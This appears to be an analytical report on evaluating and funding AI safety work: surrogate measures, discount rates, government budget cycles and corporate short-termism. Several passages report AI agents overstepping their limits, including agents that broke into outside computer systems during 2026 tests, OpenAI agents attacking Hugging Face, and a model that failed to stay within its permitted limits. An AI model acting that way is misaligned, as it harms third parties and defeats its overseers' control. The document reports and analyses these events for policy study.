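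Small numbers make this difficult. Suppose evaluators had rated ten of twenty models as risky, and three models, all on the risky list, later caused incidents. If the ratings were worthless, this would still happen about 11 percent of the time. With five such models, the figure would be below 2 percent. Incidents at one developer may also share a cause, such as a badly configured network, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single incident.

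An evaluation can also be accurate but measure something other than what later goes wrong. Testers who find that a model can break into a server have measured its ability, not how likely it is to do so without instructions. They may have tested one agent with limited tools, while the developer later ran many with wider access. An agent can also cause harm during training or testing, before testers finish the evaluation meant to inform its release.

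Incident counts can be misleading. Better monitoring reveals incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed, so a safer developer can appear to have more of them. If developers spend more on security after an incident and this prevents another, a correct warning about the next model may look like a false alarm. A useful record would therefore include near misses, the hours agents ran, the access they had and the safeguards in force, along with the evaluation results.

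### Papers and trained researchers

Publications are the easiest result of a research grant to count. A paper protects people only once a developer uses its method or another researcher builds on it, so adoption is a better surrogate than the number of papers. But adoption takes longer to observe, and a funder that measures results for one year may see only drafts.

Training programmes have a similar problem, since their benefit depends on what participants do years later. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned a model that converts these effects into quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a machine learning research scientist of average ability. The scientist works in the present, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand deliberate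 attempts to fool them.

The model gives other work more or less weight. A year of research that someone does t years from now counts roughly as

type × ability × relevance × productivity × chance of staying in the field × (1 − d)^t,

where type compares the person's role with that of a research scientist, and d is the research discount rate, the yearly fall in the value of research that starts later. The default for d is 20 percent. Suppose a student has a 60 percent chance of doing a year of research in six years' time, on a topic twice as relevant as the standard one, and matches the standard scientist in other respects. That year counts as 2 × 0.6 × 0.8^6, or about 0.31.

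A programme's benefit is the expected number of these years with the programme minus the expected number without it. The table below gives the Center's tentative results for six programmes. NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference.

| Programme | Aimed at | Cost | Research years added | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | Students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | Students | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
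| Undergraduate stipends | Students | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition | Professionals | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | Professionals | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social event at NeurIPS | Professionals | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The Center warns readers not to take the numbers out of context. The programmes differ greatly in size, and the model leaves out the Atlas Fellowship's aims other than safety research. The result for the social event also holds only if the event, which cost $5,200, added 150 years of research, and that figure depends on guesses about how a conversation changes a career.

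### How the research discount rate changes the ranking

The Center's main argument for a 20 percent rate is that young research fields grow quickly and early researchers influence everyone who follows. The Center thinks that if research into the inner workings of AI models had begun a year earlier, the field might now have 20 percent more researchers. It also considers 30 percent plausible. Someone who thinks research will be more useful once stronger models exist could choose a negative rate.

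The choice between discount rates of 20 and −20 percent matters far more than the gap between 3 and 7 percent in government guidance. At 20 percent, one research year today is worth about six research years that begin in eight years' time, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. At −20 percent, it is worth only 0.23 of one of those later years. The default rate of 20 percent also acts much like a short evaluation horizon. If a programme produced the same amount of research every year forever, 89 percent of its value would fall in the first ten years.

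A higher discount rate makes student programmes look worse relative to professional ones, because students do their research later. Among the student programmes, it most disadvantages the Atlas Fellowship, whose participants are younger, and favours the student group, whose members are older. The professional programmes rank in the same order at every rate. At very low rates, the undergraduate stipends rank highest.

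A small change can reverse a close result. At the default rate, the competition beats the stipends by 390 research years per $1 million to 340. If all the competition's research happened immediately and all the stipends' research happened five years later, the stipends would win at any rate below about 18 percent. At 10 percent they would produce about 610 research years per $1 million, and at 30 percent only about 170.

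A topic's relevance can matter even more. The Center also modelled an imaginary prize similar to the competition, but with $15,000 less in awards and a more relevant topic (making AI systems averse to gaining power). It estimated the prize's benefit at 490 research years, compared with 26 for the competition. Most of that increase comes from a judgment about which research matters, and counting participants could not confirm that judgment.

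Funders can check other parts of the model within a few years. If a course has more good applicants than places, the organisers can choose among them by lottery and later compare how many of those admitted and those turned away work on safety. This would show how many researchers the course added, rather than how many it taught. It wouldn't show how much an extra research year lowers the risk of catastrophe. By design, the model doesn't estimate this effect, and it gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders.

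### What happens when people are rewarded for the measure

A surrogate that works well when people only observe it can fail once money depends on it. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were also more likely to buy, so clicks predict sales. If a company then rewards its designers for clicks, they will produce clickbait, which attracts people who have no interest in the product, and clicks will no longer predict sales.

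A safety benchmark can also overstate progress when a team works only to raise its score. Suppose two teams each have 100 hours. A real repair takes 10 hours, removes one dangerous behaviour and adds a point to the score. Training the model to pass one particular test question takes 2 hours and also adds a point, but the behaviour remains in other situations. The first team cares only about safety, so it makes ten repairs and gains 10 points. The second cares only about its score and gains 50 points without repairing anything. An analyst who used the first team's results to estimate how much good each point represents would conclude that the second team had done five times as much good.

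Training schemes can have this problem even when no one is dishonest. If a funder pays for each graduate who goes on to work in AI safety, the organisers earn the most by admitting people who would have entered the field anyway. The scheme may then add almost no researchers to the field, even though many of its graduates work there.

Short-term results on online platforms have sometimes been the opposite of long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook turned off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

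Using several surrogates makes them harder to game. Clickbait, for example, brings clicks but not much time on the seller's website. An AI safety funder can also keep some test questions secret, replace them regularly, and have someone with no stake in the result check a random sample of projects in depth. These steps don't fully restore the original link between the surrogates and long-run results, because people will still work towards whatever the funder rewards.

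### Using early measures to stop failed programmes

Early measures can improve decisions even when they estimate the long-run effect poorly. Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop where most of the 26 specialists in online experiments thought that effects rarely change direction over time. Results from several platforms support this view. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of cases.

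AI safety funders can't expect their short-term measures to agree this well with long-run results. Netflix compared results at two weeks with results at two months, not ten years, and could measure the same thing both times. Large platforms also run more than 10,000 experiments a year, so they have a chance to find out where their short-term measures fail. Even the specialists concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

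A funder often needs to know only whether a project has already failed. Failing a short-term check is strong evidence of this, though passing one proves little about the long run. For example, a deception detector that doesn't work on simple models built to deceive is unlikely to work on subtler ones. Similarly, a course whose graduates all leave the field has added no safety researchers.

Suppose half of a funder's 100 projects are useful, and an early check fails 80 percent of the useless ones and 10 percent of the useful ones. It fails 45 projects, only 5 of which are useful. If completing a useful project brings benefits worth five times its remaining cost, and completing a useless one brings none, completing all 45 would return about 56 percent of what they still cost, so the funder should stop them.

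Now suppose the grants are for slow, basic research, and 40 percent of the useful ones fail the check because they have little to show yet. In total, 60 grants fail, of which 20 are useful. Completing all 60 would return about 1.7 times the remaining cost, so the funder should keep paying even though two thirds of them are useless. An early check on slow work should therefore use a milestone that almost every useful project would reach, such as a working experiment, rather than one that only the quickest projects reach, such as adoption by a developer.

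A funder that stops every project that fails an early check will never find out how many would have succeeded. It could instead continue a few of them, chosen at random, and follow them for as long as the projects that passed. This would cost some money, but after several years it would show how far the funder can trust its early measures, at least for outcomes short of catastrophe.

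## How government budget cycles affect safety spending

A government can fund AI safety work one year at a time even when it accepts that the benefits will come over decades. Official cost estimates may leave out later savings, yearly budgets make it hard to hire people for long projects, and voters may reward help after a disaster more than prevention. Any of these problems can hold back spending that looks worthwhile in an appraisal, regardless of the discount rate used.

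### The ten-year window

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, normally counts ten years of effects when a bill changes taxes or benefits. These estimates, known as scores, generally add up the dollars without discounting them. Late savings therefore count in full if they fall before the cut-off date, and any that fall after it are left out.

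Suppose a bill guarantees $100 million a year for ten years to protect government computers from AI agents. From year 8 to year 20, it would save the government $300 million a year in repairs. Over the first ten years, it would cost $1 billion and save $900 million, so its score shows a $100 million increase in the deficit. The sponsors may have to find that money elsewhere or drop the bill. Over twenty years, the bill would save $2.9 billion more than it costs.

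Supporters of preventive medicine have long objected to this rule, because treating obesity today may avoid the cost of treating diabetes fifteen years from now. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Preventive Health Savings Act, which would have let budget committee leaders ask CBO about savings after the tenth year. The Senate didn't pass it before that Congress ended.

A longer budget window wouldn't always strengthen the case for prevention. CBO told Congress in 2009 that most preventive services raise total medical spending, because doctors have to provide them to many people to prevent one illness. People who live longer also draw pensions for more years. And distant savings are easy to overstate, so a sponsor could use them to excuse spending that adds to the deficit now.

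Even a longer window would leave out most of the benefit of AI safety spending. A budget score includes effects on the government's finances, but not the lives a programme saves. It also measures changes from a forecast of the budget, so if that forecast contains no AI catastrophe, preventing one is scored as saving nothing.

The ten-year window also has little effect on existing safety institutes, because Congress funds them through yearly spending bills. The institutes compete with other agencies for the same year's money, and Congress does not formally count later savings when dividing it. The window would matter more if Congress tried to create a safety fund with guaranteed income.

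### One year at a time

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main US government office for testing advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Congress funds through a yearly appropriations act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

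That act often comes late. The 2026 fiscal year began on 1 October 2025, but the spending package that covered NIST didn't reach the president until 22 January 2026, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026). The package gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

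Managers had to plan for a much wider range of outcomes. The White House had asked for a $325 million cut to NIST, while a House panel proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reports. The next year was similarly uncertain. In May 2026 the House proposed cutting NIST by $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing bills in November, six weeks into the fiscal year. By then the government was running on a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's spending rate and bar them from starting new projects.

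This makes hiring harder. Someone considering leaving an AI company for a two-year post at CAISI can count on less than one year of funding. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI needs more resources to attract experts for "tours of duty". But he blamed the difficulty mainly on higher pay at private companies, which a longer budget wouldn't help CAISI match unless it was also larger.

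A longer budget cycle would not protect CAISI from political interference either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Yearly votes can even protect an agency, as when Congress rejected the proposed cut to NIST for 2026. The same bill barred agencies from cutting more than 5 percent of a programme's staff or funding without Congress's approval.

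### What voters reward

The best-known evidence that voters undervalue prevention comes from research on natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines US data on disasters, government spending and election returns. It compares counties across presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 to test whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more on relief or on preparedness.

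Healy and Malhotra found that the incumbent president's party gained votes from disaster relief spending but not from preparedness spending. Econlib, an economics website, reports that the party's vote share rose sharply with relief spending in an earlier version of their paper. Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness avoids about $15 of future damage. They concluded that voters give governments a reason to spend too little on preparedness.

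Short terms of office don't fully explain this result. If the $15 of avoided damage were spread evenly over thirty years, $2 of it would fall within a four-year presidential term, which is twice the original cost. The larger problem may be that voters can't see damage that didn't happen. A relief payment has a known recipient and date, but nobody can tell before a flood whose house a flood wall will save, and it's often unclear afterward too.

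Other research supports the finding about relief. After the 2002 Elbe floods in Germany, Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011) found that the government's response raised the ruling party's vote share by about 7 percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of that gain lasted until the 2005 election, and none remained by the 2009 election.

The finding about preparedness is more open to dispute. Governments spend much less on preparedness than on relief, so its effect on votes could be too small to detect. Gailmard and Patty (2019) also argue that it can be rational for voters to reward only relief. After a disaster, people can see that help is necessary, but beforehand they can't easily tell useful protection from spending that mainly benefits a politician's allies. If that is right, governments could win more support for prevention by letting independent experts confirm that it is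 needed.

Experience of disasters doesn't seem to make people much more willing to support preparedness spending. Americans in areas prone to fires or hurricanes are no more willing than people who face little danger. An AI incident may therefore increase demand for an emergency response without increasing demand for long-term research.

Voters may treat AI differently, but the two pieces of evidence for this don't show that a politician would gain votes by funding research with a ten-year lag. The podcast host Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, but the poll was about rules, not taxes. He also judges that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash in the November 2026 congressional elections, but by then voters had seen several alarming incidents.

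### How long the commitments last

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, usually before their release, and funds research into making them safer. In its 2025 spending review, the government allocated £2 billion to AI for the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. The institute's share is £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That averages £60 million a year, close to the yearly budget of about £66 million that Mint reports.

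| Commitment | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, 2025 spending review | £240 million | Part of a four-year allocation, 2026-27 to 2029-30 |
| UK institute, October 2026 Budget | £120 million more | Not stated in the announcement |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | One year |
| CAISI, bill before the House in mid-2026 | $20 million a year | Continuing, if Congress provides the money each year |

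HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the £120 million. Spread over the three financial years from 2027-28, the money would add £40 million a year, but the institute could also spend it all in one year and then have to shrink. The same announcement does specify a period for the AI Economics Institute, which gets £23 million "over the next three years".

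CAISI has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. The British institute gets nearly nine times as much, based on Mint's figures. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. On either estimate, the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

### Foresight or reaction to incidents

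Britain set up its institute in November 2023, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. It committed the £240 million in June 2025. Both decisions came before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. This is good evidence that a government will pay for some protection before anything has gone badly wrong.

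It is harder to tell what prompted the October 2026 funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes that the announcement followed months of growing concern about those incidents. The announcement also came two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Officials can hardly have planned the package in two days, so the PHP flaws probably affected its presentation more than its contents. They did have enough time to change what it paid for in response to the earlier incidents.

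Parts of the package do look like a reaction, such as the £40 million that Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents. The £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab looks more like foresight, since the Treasury justified it by citing future threats rather than a recent outbreak. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*, quotes Matt Clifford of Anthropic praising the government's "foresight" in opening the lab. His praise is weak evidence because he used to advise the prime minister on AI and his company is supporting the lab.

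In the United States, the push for more money also began before the best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In late June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At that meeting, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise yearly funding from $20 million to $100 million, then withdrew it because he couldn't yet say what CAISI would need. After OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, he cited it as proof of urgency and again gave a figure near $100 million.

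It may have changed more minds among his colleagues. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic researcher's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action on AI. Dated budget requests would help settle the question in both countries. If British officials asked for the £120 million before July 2026, the incidents can't have prompted the request, though they may have helped it succeed.

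### Whether short-termism explains low spending

Pre-release testing produces results so quickly that even a government that cared only about the next two years should want to fund it. CAISI does mostly this kind of work and gets $10 million a year. A short horizon could explain why a government neglects basic research or training, but it's a poor explanation for a small testing budget.

One alternative explanation is that most of the benefit goes to other countries. Suppose £120 million of British spending prevents £6 billion of expected harm, spread evenly across the world's people. Britain has just over 0.8 percent of the world's population, so its share of the benefit is about £50 million. A government that counts only its own citizens would refuse to pay, even though the expected benefit to the world is fifty times the cost.

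If counting three times as many years tripled the benefit in this example, Britain's share would rise to about £150 million and the spending would pass the test. A short horizon and a small national share can therefore together rule out a programme that neither would rule out alone. International cost-sharing would also solve the problem, since each country could contribute to protection that all of them receive.

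The United States spends much less than Britain, although it has about five times as many people to protect and would spend more if national shares alone determined spending. It may be relying partly on Britain. The two institutes have agreed to share research and testing, and Transformer notes that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Britain also gets benefits that it doesn't have to share. Reid describes Britain's AI funding as part of an effort to stay relevant as an "honest broker" in monitoring and regulating AI, despite lagging behind the United States and China in building models.

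Officials may also doubt that the danger is large. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million would spend little to prevent it, however long the evaluation horizon. Wiblin describes President Trump as strongly opposed to binding AI rules, and CAISI's treatment in 2026 suggests that the administration gave the agency low priority. But an official could take the risk seriously and still distrust the agency or think that companies should pay for the tests, so this evidence doesn't prove that officials doubt the danger.

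Governments may also keep commitments short so that they can stop programmes that fail. This can be sensible when early results are informative, as in the option value calculations. But if this were the reason, we would expect budgets to rise or fall with results, and CAISI's budget has stayed the same for three years while AI models and its workload changed greatly.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
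|---|---|
| Officials look only a few years ahead | Spending rises when budgets become longer, though officials' view of the risk stays the same |
| Other countries get most of the benefit | A country pays more once others agree to match its contribution |
| Officials doubt the risk | Spending stays low even on work that helps within months, and rises when officials' own risk estimates rise |
| Short commitments let governments drop failures | Renewals follow results that officials named in advance |

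The American record fits doubt or low priority better than short-sightedness, but one small agency is weak evidence. The British record suggests more foresight, but it doesn't show that the institute receives as much funding as its future benefits would justify if they were fully counted. Comparing several countries before and after they lengthened their budget cycles would provide better evidence than either record.

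### Multi-year settlements

British spending reviews fix departments' budgets for several years. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets to 2028-29 and investment budgets to 2029-30. It also made some longer commitments, including £39 billion for a ten-year housing programme and a ten-year fund for certain city regions. Ministers could therefore choose to give a safety institute a ten-year budget. Policy Connect reports that the science department, which runs the AI Security Institute, has decided to set ten-year research budgets.

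The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk British research, shows that multi-year funding can work for an unproven organisation. It started with £800 million over five years, and the 2025 review gave it at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). Its funding therefore rose from an average of £160 million a year to at least £250 million. The law that created the agency also prevents ministers from closing it in its first ten years. It's too early to tell whether this security has produced better research, but it has removed one reason for scientists to avoid joining.

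A later government can still change a settlement. Parliament approves spending every year, and a new chancellor can reopen the figures. The AI Security Institute gained an extra £120 million through a change of this kind, and another Budget could cut its funding. Multi-year funding also makes bad projects slower to stop. Ministers could reduce this problem by guaranteeing funding for the institute's core staff for several years and reviewing its individual projects more often.

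### Dedicated funds

A ring-fenced fund reserves money for one purpose but doesn't guarantee that more will follow. Funding has varied widely for the US Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to replace old government computer systems. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* lists $100 million in fiscal 2018, $25 million in each of the next three years, and then $1 billion from an emergency law in 2021. Congress added $50 million in 2023 but took back $100 million in 2024. For fiscal 2027, the House and Senate proposals would each provide only $5 million.

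The fund has still invested more than $1.1 billion in 74 projects, so a large payment in a good year can support work for some time. However, most of its money came from a single emergency law, and Congress later took some back. A safety fund set up after an AI incident might likewise receive a large payment while the public was alarmed, then face cuts once attention moved elsewhere.

Some British schemes depend less on any single budget because they pool money from several funders. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under control, has raised more than £27 million from a coalition that includes OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Pooling also lets contributors from several countries share the cost of work whose benefits cross borders.

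The AI Biosecurity Lab will go further by operating as an independent non-profit. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies are offering computing power, access to their models and technical support, so staff salaries will have to come from the public money or from donors. Relying on the two companies' models may also make it harder for the lab to criticise them.

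### Bodies that speak for future generations

Wales has gone furthest in representing future people in government. A 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise them. The commissioner can review how a body makes its decisions and recommend changes, and the body must publish a response. The commissioner can't block a decision or set a budget.

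In the best-known case, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway around the city of Newport. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, but the first minister cited its cost and its environmental effects, so nobody can tell how much difference she made. Stopping a project is also easier for an adviser than persuading ministers to spend more on something voters can't see.

Such bodies can be short-lived. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and didn't renew it after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary appointed a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then turned the post into a deputy role with fewer powers in 2012. A commissioner with the Welsh commissioner's powers could make ministers explain publicly why a safety institute's funding has no stated period, but ministers could then leave the budget unchanged.

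## How company and grant cycles affect safety spending

AI developers and private funders also work on short cycles, though they don't need a yearly vote in a legislature. Public companies report to investors every quarter, and researchers who depend on grants may have to ask for more money every year or two. Economists have worked out how the pressure of quarterly reporting can reduce good long-term investment even when investors know what managers are doing.

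### Why managers cut investment that investors can't see

An influential explanation comes from Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. He describes a company whose earnings have a lasting part, which changes gradually, and a part that is only luck. The argument runs as follows:

1. Investors see only total earnings. When earnings rise, they assume that some of the rise will last, so they expect more in every later year and pay more for the shares.
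2. Managers can raise this year's earnings by cutting an investment that investors can't see, such as extra staff time for customers. The company then loses more next year than it gained.
3. Managers who care about today's share price make such cuts. They may want to sell shares, fear a takeover or need to issue new shares soon.
4. Investors expect the cuts and allow for them, so the higher earnings fool nobody.

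Managers still have to make cuts because investors expect them. Suppose a company's true earnings are $100 million, and investors expect managers to have added $5 million by cutting. If managers report $105 million, investors correctly infer $100 million. If managers make no cuts and report $100 million, investors infer only $95 million. Everyone would do better if the cuts ended and investors stopped allowing for them, but a manager who stops alone lowers the company's share price.

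Stein's model also shows how strong the pressure is. Let r be the return investors require, π the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell at today's price, and α the amount by which investors raise their forecast for each later year when earnings rise by one dollar. Bringing forward an extra dollar of earnings adds α/r to the share price. It costs c′ dollars next year, but managers bear that cost only on the shares they keep. They go on cutting until

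1 + π × α/r = (1 − π) × c′/(1 + r).

If managers sell no shares, c′ equals 1 + r, and they give up only investments that return less than r. If r is 10 percent, π is 5 percent and α is 0.2, c′ is about 1.27, so managers give up unseen investments that return less than 27 percent. If α is 0.5, the threshold rises to 45 percent.

Safety research at an AI company is vulnerable to cuts because a manager can move its people or computing power to the next product without investors noticing. Investors can see a new data centre, and company accounts usually list research and development separately, but the accounts rarely show how much of the research budget goes to safety.

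Stein expected less of this pressure at start-ups, because investors can tell little about a company's future from its current earnings when it has no finished product, which lowers α. Even if α were zero, managers in the example would reject investments that are hidden from investors and return less than 16 percent, since investors who can't see a cut don't lower the share price for its later cost. An AI developer may come under more pressure as its sales grow and investors learn to judge its prospects from them.

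### What executives say they would do

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed finance executives at 401 companies, with a response rate of 10.4 percent. They found that 78 percent of the executives said they would give up some economic value to keep earnings smooth.

| Possible action | Public companies | Public technology companies | Private companies |
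|---|---|---|---|
| Cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Delay a new project, at a small loss of value | 55.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% | 12.8% | 13.6% |

These answers fit Stein's model, but they don't show how much less companies invest as a result. Executives described small or moderate sacrifices, and people don't always do what they say they would. The question also grouped research with advertising and maintenance, so some of those who agreed might not have cut research.

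The private companies' answers suggest that staying off the stock market wouldn't remove the pressure to meet earnings targets. Almost 70 percent of them said that meeting these targets helped them avoid breaking the conditions of their loans, compared with 27 percent of public companies. A private AI developer that borrows heavily could face the same pressure.

Other evidence of short-termism is ambiguous. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites surveys in which companies demanded higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justified. Stein's model predicts this, but managers may also require high returns because they know that the people proposing projects are too optimistic.

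However, share prices generally rise when companies announce more investment, which the economist Michael Jensen took as a sign that managers have no reason to cut it. Stein replied that if managers accept only exceptionally good projects, any project they announce is good news, so the rise doesn't show that they invest enough. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* argues that traders don't have to hold shares until an investment pays off. They gain as soon as the price rises, so even people who trade every week can have reason to welcome a ten-year project.

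AI investors seem willing to wait for profits. Anthropic has lost money every year since its founding in 2021, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), yet it planned a share offering that would value it at about $2 trillion, roughly thirty times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that price must expect large earnings many years from now. But their patience with losses doesn't show that they would accept lower earnings for safety.

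### Short horizons or competition

A patient company may also spend too little on safety. Suppose a developer could delay a model by three months for more testing. Delaying alone would cost it $1 billion of business lost to rivals. The delay would prevent $2 billion of expected harm, but only a tenth of that, $200 million, would fall on the company. It would refuse to delay even if its owners planned for the next century and didn't discount future losses.

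If every developer delayed, customers couldn't switch to a competitor, so the company might lose only $100 million and would agree to delay. It would also delay alone if the law made it pay for all the harm it caused, because the delay would save it $2 billion. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

| Reason for low spending | What could help | What would leave the problem in place |
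|---|---|---|
| Investors judge managers on this year's earnings | Published safety spending, or pay that depends on results years later | A joint delay of new models, which doesn't protect unseen research |
| Rivals gain from one company's delay | An agreement or law that binds all of them | More patient shareholders at one company |
| Outsiders bear most of the harm | Liability, safety rules or public funding | Long-term pay tied only to the company's own profits |

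According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic's decision probably cost it billions of dollars and didn't prevent the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had hoped to avoid.

Developers now ask for remedies that address competitive pressure. In 2026 Anthropic argued for a verifiable way to slow or pause development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing development. Until a rule that binds everyone exists, a company gives up little by asking for one, so these requests are weaker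 evidence of its priorities than what it gives up on its own.

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has argued that business customers want models that are easy to control and understand. If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to fund safety research on those qualities, even on a short horizon. They have less reason to fund protection against dangers that customers have not yet encountered.

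### Two promises

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend four years using 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on research into aligning AI far more capable than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, in May 2024, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune magazine reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share. Without published accounts of how the computing power was used, outsiders can't tell how much the team received.

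Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, it would have mattered less over time because it covered only the computing power secured by 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20 percent of today's amount is 10 percent of next year's and 1.25 percent of the amount four years from now. The promise also set no yearly amounts, so nobody could have shown after one year that OpenAI was behind. A company's leaders can make such a promise long before it comes due and leave their successors to decide whether to keep it.

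Anthropic promised in 2023 not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. It loosened parts of this policy as they came due. The original version required it to define its fourth safety level before releasing a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released such a model without the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company said it had defined the level of ability that would trigger fourth-level safeguards.

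In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition suggests that competition drove the change more than a short horizon did, because a company that only wanted to avoid the immediate cost of pausing would have no reason to make an exception when it was ahead. But competition can also be an excuse. The policy would be easier to judge if Anthropic said how large a lead it would need and who would measure it.

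### Whether the 2026 pauses were planned

After the incidents of summer 2026, developers gave up things that a company interested only in the next quarter would have kept:

- On 23 July, Anthropic halted all its tests of models' hacking abilities, according to The Signal, a daily newsletter. It later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.
- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
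- In September, OpenAI paused other training and use of its most capable models after a further incident, and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.
- The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

Most of these steps look reactive. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic halted its tests two days later, one day before it identified incidents of its own. For a planned pause, the company would have written down the trigger and the condition for restarting beforehand, and outsiders cannot check a condition such as "when we are confident".

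The shelved release comes closest to a planned step, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public could use the model. But the summer's incidents may have made OpenAI stricter about results it would once have accepted. Its earlier release decisions, and any limits it set before July, would help show whether it changed its standard.

The pauses are evidence against the claim that developers always put immediate revenue first. But even a manager who looked only one year ahead could have had good reason to pause. Another break-in within weeks could have led to lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, and both companies were preparing to raise large sums. The pauses therefore don't show that developers value distant benefits properly.

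Some staff acted against their own short-term interests. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, before his shares had vested, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". One resignation is weak evidence of how a company divides its budget, but if many people who worry about the danger leave, those who remain may defend safety spending less strongly.

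### How much developers spend

Anthropic has published one of the few figures on safety spending. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. The share was 12 percent for research that AI systems carried out themselves. These are the company's own figures, and one week may not be typical. Anthropic calls them conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

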